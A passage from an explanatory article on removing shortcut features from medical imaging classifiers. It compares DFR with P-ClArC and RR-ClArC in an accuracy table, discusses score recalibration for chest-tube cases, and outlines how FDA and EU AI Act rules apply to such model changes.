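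Delzer and Bender compared DFR with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on the tissue images from two hospitals and on microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. The network had to classify the follicles by maturity but could use their size as a shortcut. The less imbalanced version of the tissue data had equal numbers of healthy images from each hospital, but 98% of the cancer images still came from one. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the accuracy in the worst group, in percent.

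| Images | Uncorrected | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, both classes imbalanced | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
| Tissue, one class imbalanced | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |

Neither approach was consistently better. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. On the tissue images it had only eight per group, taken from the original training data. In most experiments with so few images, the network already classified all of them correctly, so retraining had little to correct. Held-out images would probably have helped. The researchers also trained the network further after applying the projection, an advantage P-ClArC does not usually have. The follicle test set contained only about 150 images, so different results on a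 few of them could change the ranking.

Both approaches depend on correct artifact labels. When Delzer and Bender obtained the labels by clustering heatmaps, the average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 82.7% to 76.1% with DFR. With RR-ClArC it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was worse than no correction, while P-ClArC rose slightly to 78.3%. With one disease and five artifacts, there are 64 possible groups, and many will contain few or no patients. Bender and colleagues list this as a limit of DFR, but it applies equally to the test set. A practical compromise is to test each artifact separately, then the combinations that occur often.

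An even simpler baseline changes none of the model's weights. Kina and Petersen recalibrated a DenseNet's scores separately for patients with and without a chest tube, weighting the data so that the disease was equally common in both groups. The AUROC for distinguishing untreated collapsed lungs from healthy lungs with a tube rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while the AUROC for distinguishing treated collapsed lungs from healthy lungs without a tube fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for DFR and 0.62 for DFR with recalibrated scores.

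Recalibration of this kind normally keeps the order of patients within each group, so the gain came from shifting the two groups' scores relative to each other. The original scores must already have contained information about the disease. Using the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a tube. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images. Kina and Petersen did not compare recalibration with removing a direction.

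### What regulators require

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* names robustness, fairness and transparency as shared aims of the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidance and the oversight of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan that covers the change, known as a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their benefits and risks.

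The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the law) after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Neither set of rules specifies how to test the removal of a concept direction or how much sensitivity may be lost, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify both the test and the limit. For the pacemaker correction, a plan could name the four patient groups, give the minimum number of patients in each, and set the maximum loss of sensitivity or specificity allowed for release.
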